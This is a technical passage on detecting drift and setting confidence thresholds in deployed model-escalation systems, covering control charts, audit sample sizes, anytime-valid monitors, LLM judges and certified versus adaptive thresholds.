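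An anchor set with correct answers gives some information about errors, but very little if the set is small. If a system escalates 20% of 48 representative cases, it answers about 38 itself. At a selective risk of 5%, the team would expect about two of those answers to be wrong. If the new model's selective risk were 12%, there would still be about a 15% chance of two or fewer errors.

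## Detecting drift from escalation counts and audited cases

A team that replaces a model knows when the change will happen and can compare the two versions in advance. Most other shifts happen without notice, so operators have to look for them while the system runs. Escalation counts are free and available immediately, but they only show how the scores have moved. Audits, in which a person checks the model's answers, take time and money but measure errors directly.

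### A control chart for the escalation rate

The simplest monitor is a control chart, which factories use to check whether a process has changed. The operator plots the escalation rate for each batch of cases and investigates any batch that falls outside fixed limits. Suppose a system normally escalates 20% of cases and each batch has 1,000 cases. If the cases are independent, the rate has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the normal rate, here about 16% and 24%. An unchanged system crosses them about once every 370 batches.

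Small changes take longer to detect. If the true rate rises to 22%, a batch of 1,000 crosses the upper limit only about 8% of the time, so the alarm comes after about 12 batches on average. With batches of 10,000, the limits narrow to 18.8% and 21.2%, and the first batch would almost certainly cross the upper one.

Real cases are rarely independent. If a system escalates 18% of cases on weekdays and 25% at weekends, the average is 20% and the chart raises an alarm nearly every weekend. Separate charts for weekdays and weekends prevent these alarms. When the causes of variation are unknown, the operator can set the limits from the spread of past daily rates instead of the formula.

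In the 2020 sepsis alert data, the 24 hospitals averaged about 420 patients each, and 9.4% of patients had an alert on a given day. Two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the average hospital had about 290 patients, and 15% of them had an alert. The chart's upper limit for that many patients is just under 15%, so it would have been on the edge of an alarm. A week later the share was 21%, far above the limit. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so a chart might have given about a week's warning. The true limits would be somewhat wider, because patients who stay for several days appear in several daily counts.

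In the thousand-case example, the limits are about 35% and 45%. Shift A (70%) and shift B (20%) both trigger the alarm, but shift C (40%) doesn't. An upper limit alone would miss shift B, as it would have on the Swiss Philips machine.

### Ten thresholds instead of one

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) applies a similar idea to ten thresholds at once, using a three-step detector that does not need the correct answers.

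1. The operator collects a large set of ordinary cases and scores them with the model. For each of ten coverage targets spread between 10% and 100%, a search finds a threshold at which the true coverage is very likely to be at least the target.
2. For each threshold, the operator stores a lower bound on coverage. This is the smallest true coverage at which keeping more cases than the model actually kept would still have a small, fixed chance of happening. If the model keeps 60% of 49,000 ordinary cases, the bound is about 59.3%.
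3. In use, the detector takes a window of recent cases and calculates the kept share at each threshold. Where the share is at or below the bound, it records the shortfall, and it averages the shortfalls over all ten thresholds. If three thresholds fall short by 4, 8 and 6 points, the average is 1.8 points. A t-test, a standard test of whether an average differs from zero, then decides whether to raise an alarm.

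The t-test matters because ordinary windows also fall outside the bounds. The kept share in a window of 1,000 cases varies by about 1.5 points by chance, which is more than the gap between the expected share and the bound. But the test treats the ten results for each case as independent, although they overlap heavily. An operator should therefore run the detector on many ordinary windows to find its actual false-alarm rate.

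Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They fitted the detector on 49,000 photographs, then altered other photographs or replaced them with unusual ones. They repeated each test on 15 random splits. The table gives results for ResNet50, an image classifier. The AUC is the chance that a shifted window gets a higher alarm score than an ordinary one.

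| Change to the photographs | Loss of accuracy | AUC, 20 images | AUC, 50 images | AUC, 200 images | AUC, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs chosen to fool classifiers | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects outside the model's categories | – | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny changes designed to mislead the model | 5.2 points | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Zoomed out to 90% | 1.8 points | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

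Strong shifts showed up within 50 images, while the mild zoom took several hundred to detect. The dip at 200 images suggests that 15 repetitions leave considerable noise. Across all shifts, the detector reached an AUC of 0.95 with 50 images. The best alternative, a statistical test that compares the model's output probabilities with those on the original data, reached 0.87, but it matched the detector with 500 images or more.

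Using ten thresholds helped with objects outside the model's categories. The share of cases kept still met its bound at a coverage target of 90%, but it fell short at lower targets, most of all around 40%. An operator whose system keeps 90% of cases would have seen nothing unusual by counting escalations at that threshold alone.

The detector stores only the ten thresholds and a bound for each, so a hospital could run it without holding any of the supplier's original images. The rival test needs those images for every check.

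Unlike the control chart, it raises an alarm only when the kept share falls. It catches shift A. In shift B, overconfident scores raise the kept share, and if they do so at all ten thresholds, there is no alarm. Adding an upper bound at each threshold would fix this.

A shift in scores can also be harmless. With 1,000 images, the detector separated the zoomed photographs perfectly, although the model lost less than two points of accuracy on them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes earlier shift detectors in general for raising false alarms when a shift leaves performance intact. Larger windows make these false alarms more likely because they reveal smaller changes.

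Shift C changes neither the inputs nor the scores, so no monitor of this type can detect it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this in two application areas by changing only the relation between inputs and outcomes. None of its label-free measures changed in any window.

### Why reviews of escalated cases aren't enough

In an escalation system, the next tier reviews every escalated case. These reviews alone aren't enough to estimate how often the cheap model is wrong overall, because they cover only cases with scores below the threshold, and the missed errors are all above it.

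Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it while working for a small-loans company, which knew whether a borrower repaid only if a loan officer had approved the loan. The company could test a model that was stricter than the officers, but it couldn't tell whether applicants the model would accept but the officers had refused would have repaid.

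When reviewers see only the cases a model escalates, their reviews can help show whether the confidence threshold could be lowered, but not whether it should be raised. Suppose the threshold is 0.90. Reviewers have seen the cases scored between 0.85 and 0.90, so the operator can calculate what would happen if the threshold fell to 0.85 and the model kept those cases. Nobody has checked the cases scored between 0.90 and 0.95, so the operator can't tell from the reviews whether those should be escalated too.

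Suppose the next tier finds that the cheap model was wrong on 120 of the 400 escalated cases in the thousand-case example. The model's total errors could then range from 120, if all 600 kept answers are right, to 720, if all of them are wrong. The true total is 150 in validation and 210 under shift C, but the next tier could find 120 errors both times.

Auditing a random sample of the cases a model kept gives an estimate of how many it should have escalated. Lawyers use the same method when software sorts documents for a court case, sampling the unread pile to estimate *elusion*, the proportion of its documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 points with 95% confidence, and that this led to an "odd fixation" on the number. That sample size is close to what the worst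 case requires, when half of the pile is relevant. If elusion is around 5%, about 460 documents give the same margin.

The audit can run continuously. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) audits every case below the threshold and a small random share of the cases above it. It weights each error by one over its chance of being audited, so at a spot-check rate of 5%, each error found among the kept cases counts as 20. If a system keeps 6,000 of 10,000 cases, audits 300 of them and finds 15 errors, the estimate is 300 missed errors, or 30 ± 15 per 1,000 cases, where the margin is approximate.

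The analysis assumes that auditors are always right. Real auditors miss some errors and reject some correct answers. If they do so at steady rates, the operator can still detect a change by comparing new audits with a baseline from the same auditors. Mixing kept cases in with escalated ones also helps, because auditors then don't know which answers the system was confident about.

### How many cases to audit

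Suppose the selective risk was 5% in validation, and the operator wants to know if it has risen to 8%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of kept cases to audit is approximately:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

For a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, this gives about 380 audited cases. The operator would expect 19 errors at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 27 or more. Other changes in the error rate need very different sample sizes.

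| Old selective risk | New selective risk | Kept cases to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | about 50 |
| 5% | 8% | about 380 |
| 5% | 6% | about 3,100 |
| 1% | 2% | about 790 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |

The time this takes depends on the audit rate. In the thousand-case example, auditing 5% of the kept cases gives 30 audits per 1,000 cases, so 380 audits take about 12,700 cases. If the selective risk has risen to 8%, users will have received about 230 extra wrong answers by then.

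Audits and escalation counts complement each other, as the three shifts show.

| Monitor | Shift A: harder inputs, calibrated scores | Shift B: overconfident scores | Shift C: same scores, more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart with two limits | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Coverage-based detector | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Audit of 380 kept cases | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

An alarm from the chart suggests shift A if the audit finds no rise in errors. If the audit finds more errors but the chart raises no alarm, a given score no longer corresponds to the same chance of error. The audit can't detect shift A because it measures only the errors among kept cases.

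### The cost of checking every week

The 380-case test is valid for one check, with the sample size fixed in advance. An operator who runs a new test every week has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. After 50 independent checks on an unchanged system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, simulates this for a customer-service assistant. A language model judges 100 conversations a week for made-up statements, and people review 20 of them. The true rate of such conversations is 28% throughout, and the limit is 30%. Testing each week separately raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

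An operator who knows how many checks there will be can divide the total allowed false-alarm probability among them, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does. With fifty checks and a total of 5%, each check gets 0.1%. But at that level, detecting a rise from 5% to 8% with 80% power takes about 900 audits per check.

An *anytime-valid* bound lets the operator check any number of times without fixing that number in advance. A 95% anytime-valid lower bound on an error rate has at least a 95% chance of holding at all moments together, whereas an ordinary one has that chance only at a single moment chosen in advance. The method works like a gambling game in which a player starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing. The player has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A statistician can construct a number that behaves like the player's fortune as long as the error rate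 stays within its limit, and tends to grow when the rate is above it. Raising the alarm when the number reaches 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false one at 5% or less.

The price is a longer wait for small changes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give an approximate formula for the delay when the error rate is above its limit from the start. With one audited case per step, the number of audits is about

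ln(1/δ) ÷ [λ × (*p* − limit) − ψ(λ) × *p*(1 − *p*)], where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here *p* is the current error rate, δ is the false-alarm budget and λ is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. With a limit of 5%, a budget of 5% and λ set to 0.29, which suits a rise to 8%, the monitor takes about 620 audits to detect that rise, while the single test takes 380. If the error rate is 15%, the monitor takes about 135 audits, but the single test would still require all 380. This seems a reasonable trade-off, since nobody knows the size of a shift in advance.

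In the glide simulation, the anytime-valid monitor raised no alarm over the 50 unchanged weeks, even though it was allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. In a second simulation, the true rate began climbing from 28% toward 63% after week 15. The weekly rate passed the limit in week 18, but the monitor did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate was about 55%.

Part of this delay comes from monitoring the average since launch, which passed 30% only in week 25. The delay is longer for systems that have been running longer. If selective risk is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, the average since launch takes three months to pass 7%. Zhang and colleagues also monitor a running average, because they want to detect lasting damage. An operator can restart the average every month or quarter, but each restart needs its own share of the false-alarm budget.

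### A few human labels and many machine labels

Human audits are expensive, while a language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply but with errors of its own. Zhang and colleagues combine the two using *prediction-powered inference*. The judge grades a large number of cases, and people check a small random sample that the judge also grades. The difference between the two on the small sample corrects the judge's result on the large one:

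estimated error rate = η × (judge's rate on the large set) + (human rate on the sample) − η × (judge's rate on the sample)

η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose the judge grades 1,500 kept cases and marks 12% as wrong. People check another 100 cases and find 8 errors. The judge marks 13 of the same 100 as wrong, including 7 of the 8 errors people found, so it is evidently too strict.

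| Reliance on the judge (η) | Estimated error rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human checks only) | 8.0% | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 7.0% | 2.7 points |

At η = 0.5, the estimate is about as precise as one from 167 human checks. At η = 1, the judge adds as much noise as it removes. With full reliance, a judge helps only if it disagrees with people less often than the monitored model is wrong, which is hard to achieve when selective risk is 5%.

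As long as Zhang and colleagues choose η at each step from earlier data, their estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, because the human sample measures the judge's bias. This holds even if a supplier replaces the judge with a stricter version. They compute an anytime-valid lower bound on the running error rate and raise an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the pre-deployment error rate by more than a set tolerance.

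The monitor was tested on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model answering questions from general-knowledge, medical and common-sense tests. Each step added one question with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, the inputs included harder questions, chosen because a larger Qwen model had got them wrong. The true running error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels.

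The quality of the judge made a larger difference. The table gives the average step at which the alarm came.

| Judge | η fixed at 1 | η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest judge and η fixed at 1, the machine labels saved almost no time. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came 170 steps after the limit was passed, about a third sooner than with human labels alone. These judges are now old, so a current one might save more time.

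Zhang and colleagues also ran trials without a harmful shift, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.15. The share of trials that had raised an alarm stayed below the target at every step. The target applies to a whole run, which is much stricter than allowing 15% per check. It is still high for a system whose operators would have to stop and investigate after an alarm. By the delay formula, cutting the target to 5% would lengthen the detection delay by about 60%.

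In a separate test on images with increasing noise, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only human labels raised one at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels for the new images, never raised an alarm.

The model answered every question in these experiments, but in an escalation system, the operator should draw both the human and the machine labels only from the cases the model keeps. Otherwise, a change in the escalated cases could set off the alarm even though the next tier corrects them.

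### Rare errors, late answers and hidden subgroups

Audits need many cases when errors are rare. Detecting a doubling of the error rate from 1 in 1,000 kept cases takes about 8,000 audited cases, most of which confirm correct answers. The same problem limits Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee for a self-adjusting threshold, because the guarantee's margin shrinks as errors accumulate, not as cases do. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that testing each outcome separately requires enough labeled cases of each. If 1% of a hospital's kept patients have a disease, an audit of 380 of them contains about four with the disease.

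Operators can audit more of the cases near the threshold, where errors are usually more common, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They still have to sample the most confident cases, since an overconfident model makes errors there too. A machine judge helps little at these error rates, because it would have to agree with people on almost every case.

Some true outcomes also arrive late. A lender learns about a default after months, and a cancer missed at screening may take up to three years to appear. A monitor that waits for such outcomes measures how the system performed when those cases came in. An expert's second opinion is available sooner, although the expert may overlook what the model overlooked. When labels arrive only occasionally, Zhang and colleagues fill the gaps with a bound calculated from unlabeled cases. In their image test, this method raised the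 alarm sooner than a monitor that used only the occasional labels, but the bound depends on an assumption about how well the unlabeled signal tracks errors, which is hard to check during a shift.

An average can also hide a large rise in errors within one group of cases. Suppose one language accounts for 10% of kept cases, and its error rate rises from 5% to 20%. The overall selective risk rises only to 6.5%, which takes about 1,400 random audits to detect. Testing that language alone takes 27 audits, and a random sample of 270 would contain about that many. An operator who records the language of each audited case and tests each language separately can therefore detect the rise with far fewer audits.

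Anytime-valid monitors have the same weakness. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents one for calibration, which checks where each true value falls within the model's predicted range. It can detect that scores have become miscalibrated even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed. In simulations, it worked well when the drift affected all inputs, but took much longer to detect drift that began in one part of the inputs and spread.

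Testing many groups brings back the problem of false alarms. With 20 languages, each tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, one false alarm is expected per check. Dividing the 5% by 20 prevents this, but roughly doubles the audits each language needs, from 27 to about 55. A random sample would need 5,500 kept cases to include 55 from a language that makes up 1% of them, so the operator should audit a larger share of the rare languages than of the common ones.

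## Certified and self-adjusting thresholds

After detecting drift, an operator still has to decide where to set the threshold. One option is to *certify* a threshold, which means using cases with known answers, the *calibration set*, to find one that very probably keeps selective risk below a target. This guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the calibration set. Another option is to let software adjust the threshold slightly after every case. This method doesn't need that resemblance, but its guarantee covers only the average over many cases.

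### An upper bound on the error rate

Suppose the target is a selective risk of at most 5%. At a threshold of 0.90, the cheap model keeps 500 calibration cases and gets 15 wrong, for an observed risk of 3.0%. That figure could be low by chance, so the operator calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate at which 15 or fewer errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Here the bound is about 4.6%, so the threshold passes. It would also pass with 16 errors, but not with 17.

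The operator wants the passing threshold with the most coverage, which requires testing several candidates. As with repeated drift checks, the simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among the tests. With ten thresholds, each test is allowed 0.5%. The bound for 15 errors in 500 then rises to about 5.6%, and the threshold of 0.90 fails.

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids most of this loss. The operator lists the thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the results, tests each in order at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The operator can certify a threshold whose true risk is above the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance.

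This example uses invented results from 1,000 calibration cases.

| Threshold | Kept cases | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 350 | 6 | 1.7% | 3.4% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% | Fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 700 | 34 | 4.9% | 6.4% | Not tested |

The certified threshold is 0.90. An operator who looked only at the observed risk would choose 0.80 and keep 200 more cases, but the true risk at such a threshold exceeds the target about half the time. According to *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), practitioners often choose thresholds this way and then describe the system as "risk-controlled".

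Certification is cautious, which reduces coverage. A threshold with a true risk of 4% meets the 5% target, but it passes the test only about one time in five with 500 kept cases and about two times in three with 2,000. A very strict threshold can also fail because it keeps too few cases. Even with no errors, the bound falls below 5% only after 59 kept cases.

### Certified judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) certifies a cascade of language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The small model Mistral-7B goes first, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 Turbo. If none is confident enough, the cascade gives no verdict. All three models are now old, but the procedure works with any models.

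The models' own probabilities were much too high, even GPT-4's. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted each judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. This cut GPT-4's calibration error by more than half.

They certified the judges one after another on 500 comparisons with known human verdicts. After finding the first judge's threshold, they removed the comparisons it did not escalate and certified the second judge on the rest. They split the cascade's allowed 10% chance of failure equally among the three judges. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so if every judge meets the target, the cascade does too.

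They repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement with people reached the target. The target was 90% for TL;DR, a collection of summaries, and 85% for Chatbot Arena.

| Method | TL;DR: comparisons judged | TL;DR: runs that met the target | Arena: comparisons judged | Arena: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
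| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold chosen by observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Certified cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Choosing the threshold by observed error met the target in about half of the runs, as expected. The certified cascade met it in 91% of runs, close to the guaranteed 90%, and judged about as many comparisons. People agreed with one another less often on the comparisons the cascade did not judge (82%) than on those it did (90%), so many of the unjudged ones were probably matters of taste.

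Averaging over five prompts made the cascade cost 2.8 times as much on Chatbot Arena as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one prompt per judge, the cascade cost 34% less than GPT-4 and still judged 60.9% of the comparisons. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports three-tier cascades that judged 73–81% of comparisons and met their target in 92–94% of runs.

### When the certificate stops applying

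All of these guarantees assume that deployment cases are *exchangeable* with calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. A new scanner, a new mix of patients or a changed rule about what counts as abusive can break this assumption. In the thousand-case example, a certificate for a selective risk of about 5% would still be correct under shift A. Under shifts B and C the true risk is 15%, but the certified risk is still about 5% because the calibration set has not changed.

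Jung and colleagues tested a mild shift by splitting the Chatbot Arena comparisons so that no chatbot appeared in both calibration and the test. At the 85% target, the cascade judged 55.4% of comparisons instead of 63.2% and still met the target in 91.0% of runs. But the questions in both halves came from visitors to the same website, so this result is weak evidence about a shift to a new language or subject. In *False Sense of Safety*, the groups in the data differed between calibration and use, and error rates exceeded their budgets. An ablation traced the overruns to the broken assumption.

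A certificate can also cover a different quantity from the one an operator cares about. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives each tier a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. The tier keeps an answer only if the set has exactly one member, and otherwise escalates. At a single tier, this limits wrong kept answers to 10% of the cases that reach it. If the tier keeps only 40% of those cases, up to a quarter of the kept answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

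### SHIFT-JEV

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as software does when routing a support ticket to a department. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks: sorting news, rating the sentiment of sentences, answering yes-or-no questions, and answering school science questions.

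The models used a risk score, so a lower threshold is stricter. A small classifier computed the score from signals such as the highest probability, the gap between the top two options and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues trained this classifier and proposed thresholds on half of the calibration cases, then certified the thresholds on the other half by fixed-sequence testing, with a 10% chance of failure.

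The familiar calibration data came from the same four tasks. The *proxy* calibration data, which stood in for whatever shift might come later, came from two other tasks, science questions and texts labeled by emotion. The nine test conditions differed from both and included bank customers' requests with 77 possible labels, financial news with 20, general-knowledge questions, news with an uneven mix of topics, and familiar questions with reworded or reordered options. With three training runs per model, there were 27 tests of each rule.

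The table shows results for a 10% target. A test counts as a violation if more than 10% of the kept answers were wrong.

| How the threshold was set | 0.6B model: coverage | 0.6B model: violations | 4B model: coverage | 4B model: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and proxy data pooled | 39.1% | 8 of 27 | 55.9% | 3 of 27 |
| Familiar data only | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.4% | 6 of 27 |
| Familiar data, with the stricter threshold for unusual inputs | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6 of 27 |
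| The stricter of the two thresholds for every input | 32.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% | 2 of 27 |

Certifying one threshold on familiar data and another on proxy data, then applying the stricter one to every input, gave the fewest violations on both models. Across targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, this method had a total of 7 violations on the smaller model and 4 on the larger, compared with 16 and 9 when only unusual inputs got the stricter threshold.

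On the larger model, the stricter rule lowered coverage by 7.4 percentage points at the 10% target, which adds 74 escalations per 1,000 shifted cases. On the smaller model, it lowered coverage by only half a point at that target but by 10.4 points at the 20% target. It also escalated more of the familiar cases, lowering the larger model's coverage on them from 92.9% to 85.3%.

Some of the improvement is automatic, because a model that answers fewer questions generally makes fewer mistakes. The pooled threshold is a fairer comparison on the larger model, where it kept 3 points more cases and had one more violation, a difference too small to show that either rule is better. The stricter rule had a clearer advantage on the smaller model.

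The choice of score mattered more than the choice of threshold rule. With the pooled threshold on the smaller model, a score based only on the highest probability had 15 violations, and a learned score based on several uncertainty signals had 5. The two scores ranked right and wrong answers almost equally well within each task. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the highest probability doesn't transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options, whereas the learned score takes that number into account.

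No confidence threshold could make the smaller model reliable on the hardest tasks. Even among the 5% of bank and financial-news cases where it was most confident, 30–60% of its answers were wrong.

At a target error rate of 5%, certification on familiar data mostly failed, and in five of the six runs the models escalated every familiar case. No violations occurred on shifted inputs, but only because the models answered almost none of them. Of the 400 cases in the certification half, 60 to 350 were kept, so the observed error rate had to be below about 2–3% to pass. In one run, the strictest threshold failed and ended the sequence, although later thresholds would have passed.

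Saeed and colleagues also made the system switch to the stricter threshold after a drift alarm. On general-knowledge questions with the smaller model, 44% of simulated streams then exceeded the target, compared with 98% under a fixed pooled threshold. With the larger model, the share fell only from 100% to 84%. In another test, where half the requests fitted none of the offered options, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38% because the stricter threshold lowered coverage without making the remaining answers safer.

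One detector compares how often the model picks each option with how often it did before. When the mix of news topics changed completely, this detector raised an alarm in 95–99% of streams, after about 36 cases. Detectors based on confidence or on the inputs caught the change in at most 1% of these streams.

The researchers found the advantage of the stricter threshold while analyzing finished experiments, so they call it a finding to be confirmed. The three training runs shared the same test questions, so the 27 tests aren't independent. Some shifts were artificial, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The guarantee holds only when new cases resemble one of the calibration sets, and even then small sets make it fragile. After updating the smaller model on new tasks, the researchers recertified it with 160 cases per task, and 11.6% of its kept answers on familiar tasks were wrong,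 above the 10% target.

### Holding the escalation rate steady

Certification uses a batch of labeled cases once. An operator can instead adjust the threshold *t* continuously, either to cap the number of escalations or to guarantee a level of performance. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), which studies a lightweight safety monitor backed by a large language model, treats these as distinct problems.

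The *rate rule* holds the escalation rate near a target. The system escalates a case if its score is below *t*, and updates *t* after every case:

new *t* = old *t* + step × (target rate − escalated)

Here "escalated" is 1 if the system escalated the case and 0 if it kept it. With a target of 40% and a step of 0.01, each escalation lowers *t* by 0.006 and each kept case raises it by 0.004. These changes cancel out when the system escalates 40% of cases.

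Adding up the updates over *T* cases shows why the average rate must converge. Each threshold between the first and the last appears once as the new value and once as the old value, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this telescoping. What remains is:

last *t* − first *t* = step × (*T* × target rate − number of escalations)

Dividing by step × *T* gives:

actual rate − target rate = (first *t* − last *t*) ÷ (step × *T*)

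If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold *t* stays close to that range, because the system escalates nothing when *t* is below 0, which makes *t* rise, and everything when *t* is above 1, which makes it fall. The first and last values of *t* therefore differ by at most 1 plus one step. With a step of 0.01 and 10,000 cases, the actual escalation rate is at most 1.01 ÷ (0.01 × 10,000), or about 1 percentage point, from the target. This holds however the inputs change, and applying the rule doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

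The same equation gives the number of escalations above the target that the system makes while it adapts. If a shift requires *t* to fall from 0.90 to 0.80, a step of 0.01 leads to 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10 extra escalations, and a step of 0.001 leads to 100. A larger step adapts faster, but it also makes the threshold fluctuate more even without a shift, so two identical cases an hour apart may be treated differently.

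Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the idea in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their systems predict a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After a miss, the next range gets wider, and after a hit, it gets slightly narrower. They prove by the same telescoping argument that the long-run share of misses converges to the target, with no assumption about the data. When they applied the method to daily price swings with a step of 0.005, it stayed near the target on all 12 stocks. A version that didn't adapt strayed far from it on several, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

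*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. For example, if 40% of cases arrive in the morning, a rate rule with a 40% target would satisfy the guarantee by escalating every case in the morning and none in the afternoon.

### Holding missed errors steady

The *risk rule* replaces escalations with errors:

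new *t* = old *t* + step × (missed error − target)

A case counts as one missed error if the cheap model kept it and got it wrong, and as zero otherwise. The target is a share of all cases, so 3% means 30 missed errors per 1,000 cases. Each missed error raises the threshold, and every other case lowers it slightly. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) made such a rule possible by extending the method of Gibbs and Candès from misses to any loss with an upper limit.

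Their method needs the correct answer after every case, but an escalation system usually has the answer for a kept case only when someone audits it. The rule therefore uses the audit weights described earlier, so at a 5% audit rate each error found counts as 20 and each unaudited case counts as 0. Without the weights, the rule would count only a twentieth of the missed errors and lower the threshold far too much. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses the same correction for a system that only sometimes receives feedback.

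Auditing some kinds of cases more often than others also requires the weights. In simulations in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026), a standard adaptive rule kept the error rate on recorded cases very near its target, but the error rate it was supposed to control moved further from the target as the shift grew. Weighting each error according to its chance of being recorded kept that error rate close to the target.

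The step should be small when errors are weighted. One audited error would raise the threshold by 0.20 with a step of 0.01, but by a more reasonable 0.02 with a step of 0.001. By the telescoping argument, a rule that starts at 0.90 and uses the smaller step can exceed its target by at most about 1.2 percentage points over 10,000 cases, averaged over the random choice of audits. At that limit, it would miss 42 errors per 1,000 instead of 30. If a shift requires a threshold of 0.97, the system lets through about 0.07 ÷ 0.001 = 70 errors above the target before the threshold reaches that level.

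Gibbs and colleagues instead control the share of the model's errors that escape review. In the validation column of the thousand-case example, 30 of 150 errors escape, or 20%. Under shift C the model makes 210 errors, so a 20% target would allow 42 to escape. An operator who cares about how many people are harmed would rather limit the number of missed errors directly.

Their bound on the deviation from the target is (1/step + 1/spot-check rate) ÷ (number of errors). With a step of 0.01, a spot-check rate of 5% and 1,500 errors in 10,000 cases, the bound is 120 ÷ 1,500, or 8 percentage points. They also prove that the guarantee still holds when an operator continuously refits the scores on audited cases, so the operator can improve the ranking of cases without starting again.

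### Both rules under shifts A and B

The table applies the two rules to 1,000 cases once the threshold has settled, using the earlier costs of 1 per escalation and 10 per error. Under shift A, it assumes that 300 of the escalated cases have calibrated scores spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90. Under shift B, it assumes that the lowest-scored 200 of the 800 kept cases contain 60 errors, the next 200 contain 30, and the top 400 contain 30. The targets, both taken from validation, are 40% for the rate rule and 30 missed errors for the risk rule. As in validation, the strong model sends humans a quarter of the cases it receives.

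| | Escalated | Reaching humans | Missed errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 400 | 100 | 30 | 5% | 700 |
| A, fixed threshold | 700 | 175 | 15 | 5% | 850 |
| A, rate rule | 400 | 100 | 60 | 10% | 1,000 |
| A, risk rule | 575 | 144 | 30 | 7% | 875 |
| B, fixed threshold | 200 | 50 | 120 | 15% | 1,400 |
| B, rate rule | 400 | 100 | 60 | 10% | 1,000 |
| B, risk rule | 600 | 150 | 30 | 7.5% | 900 |

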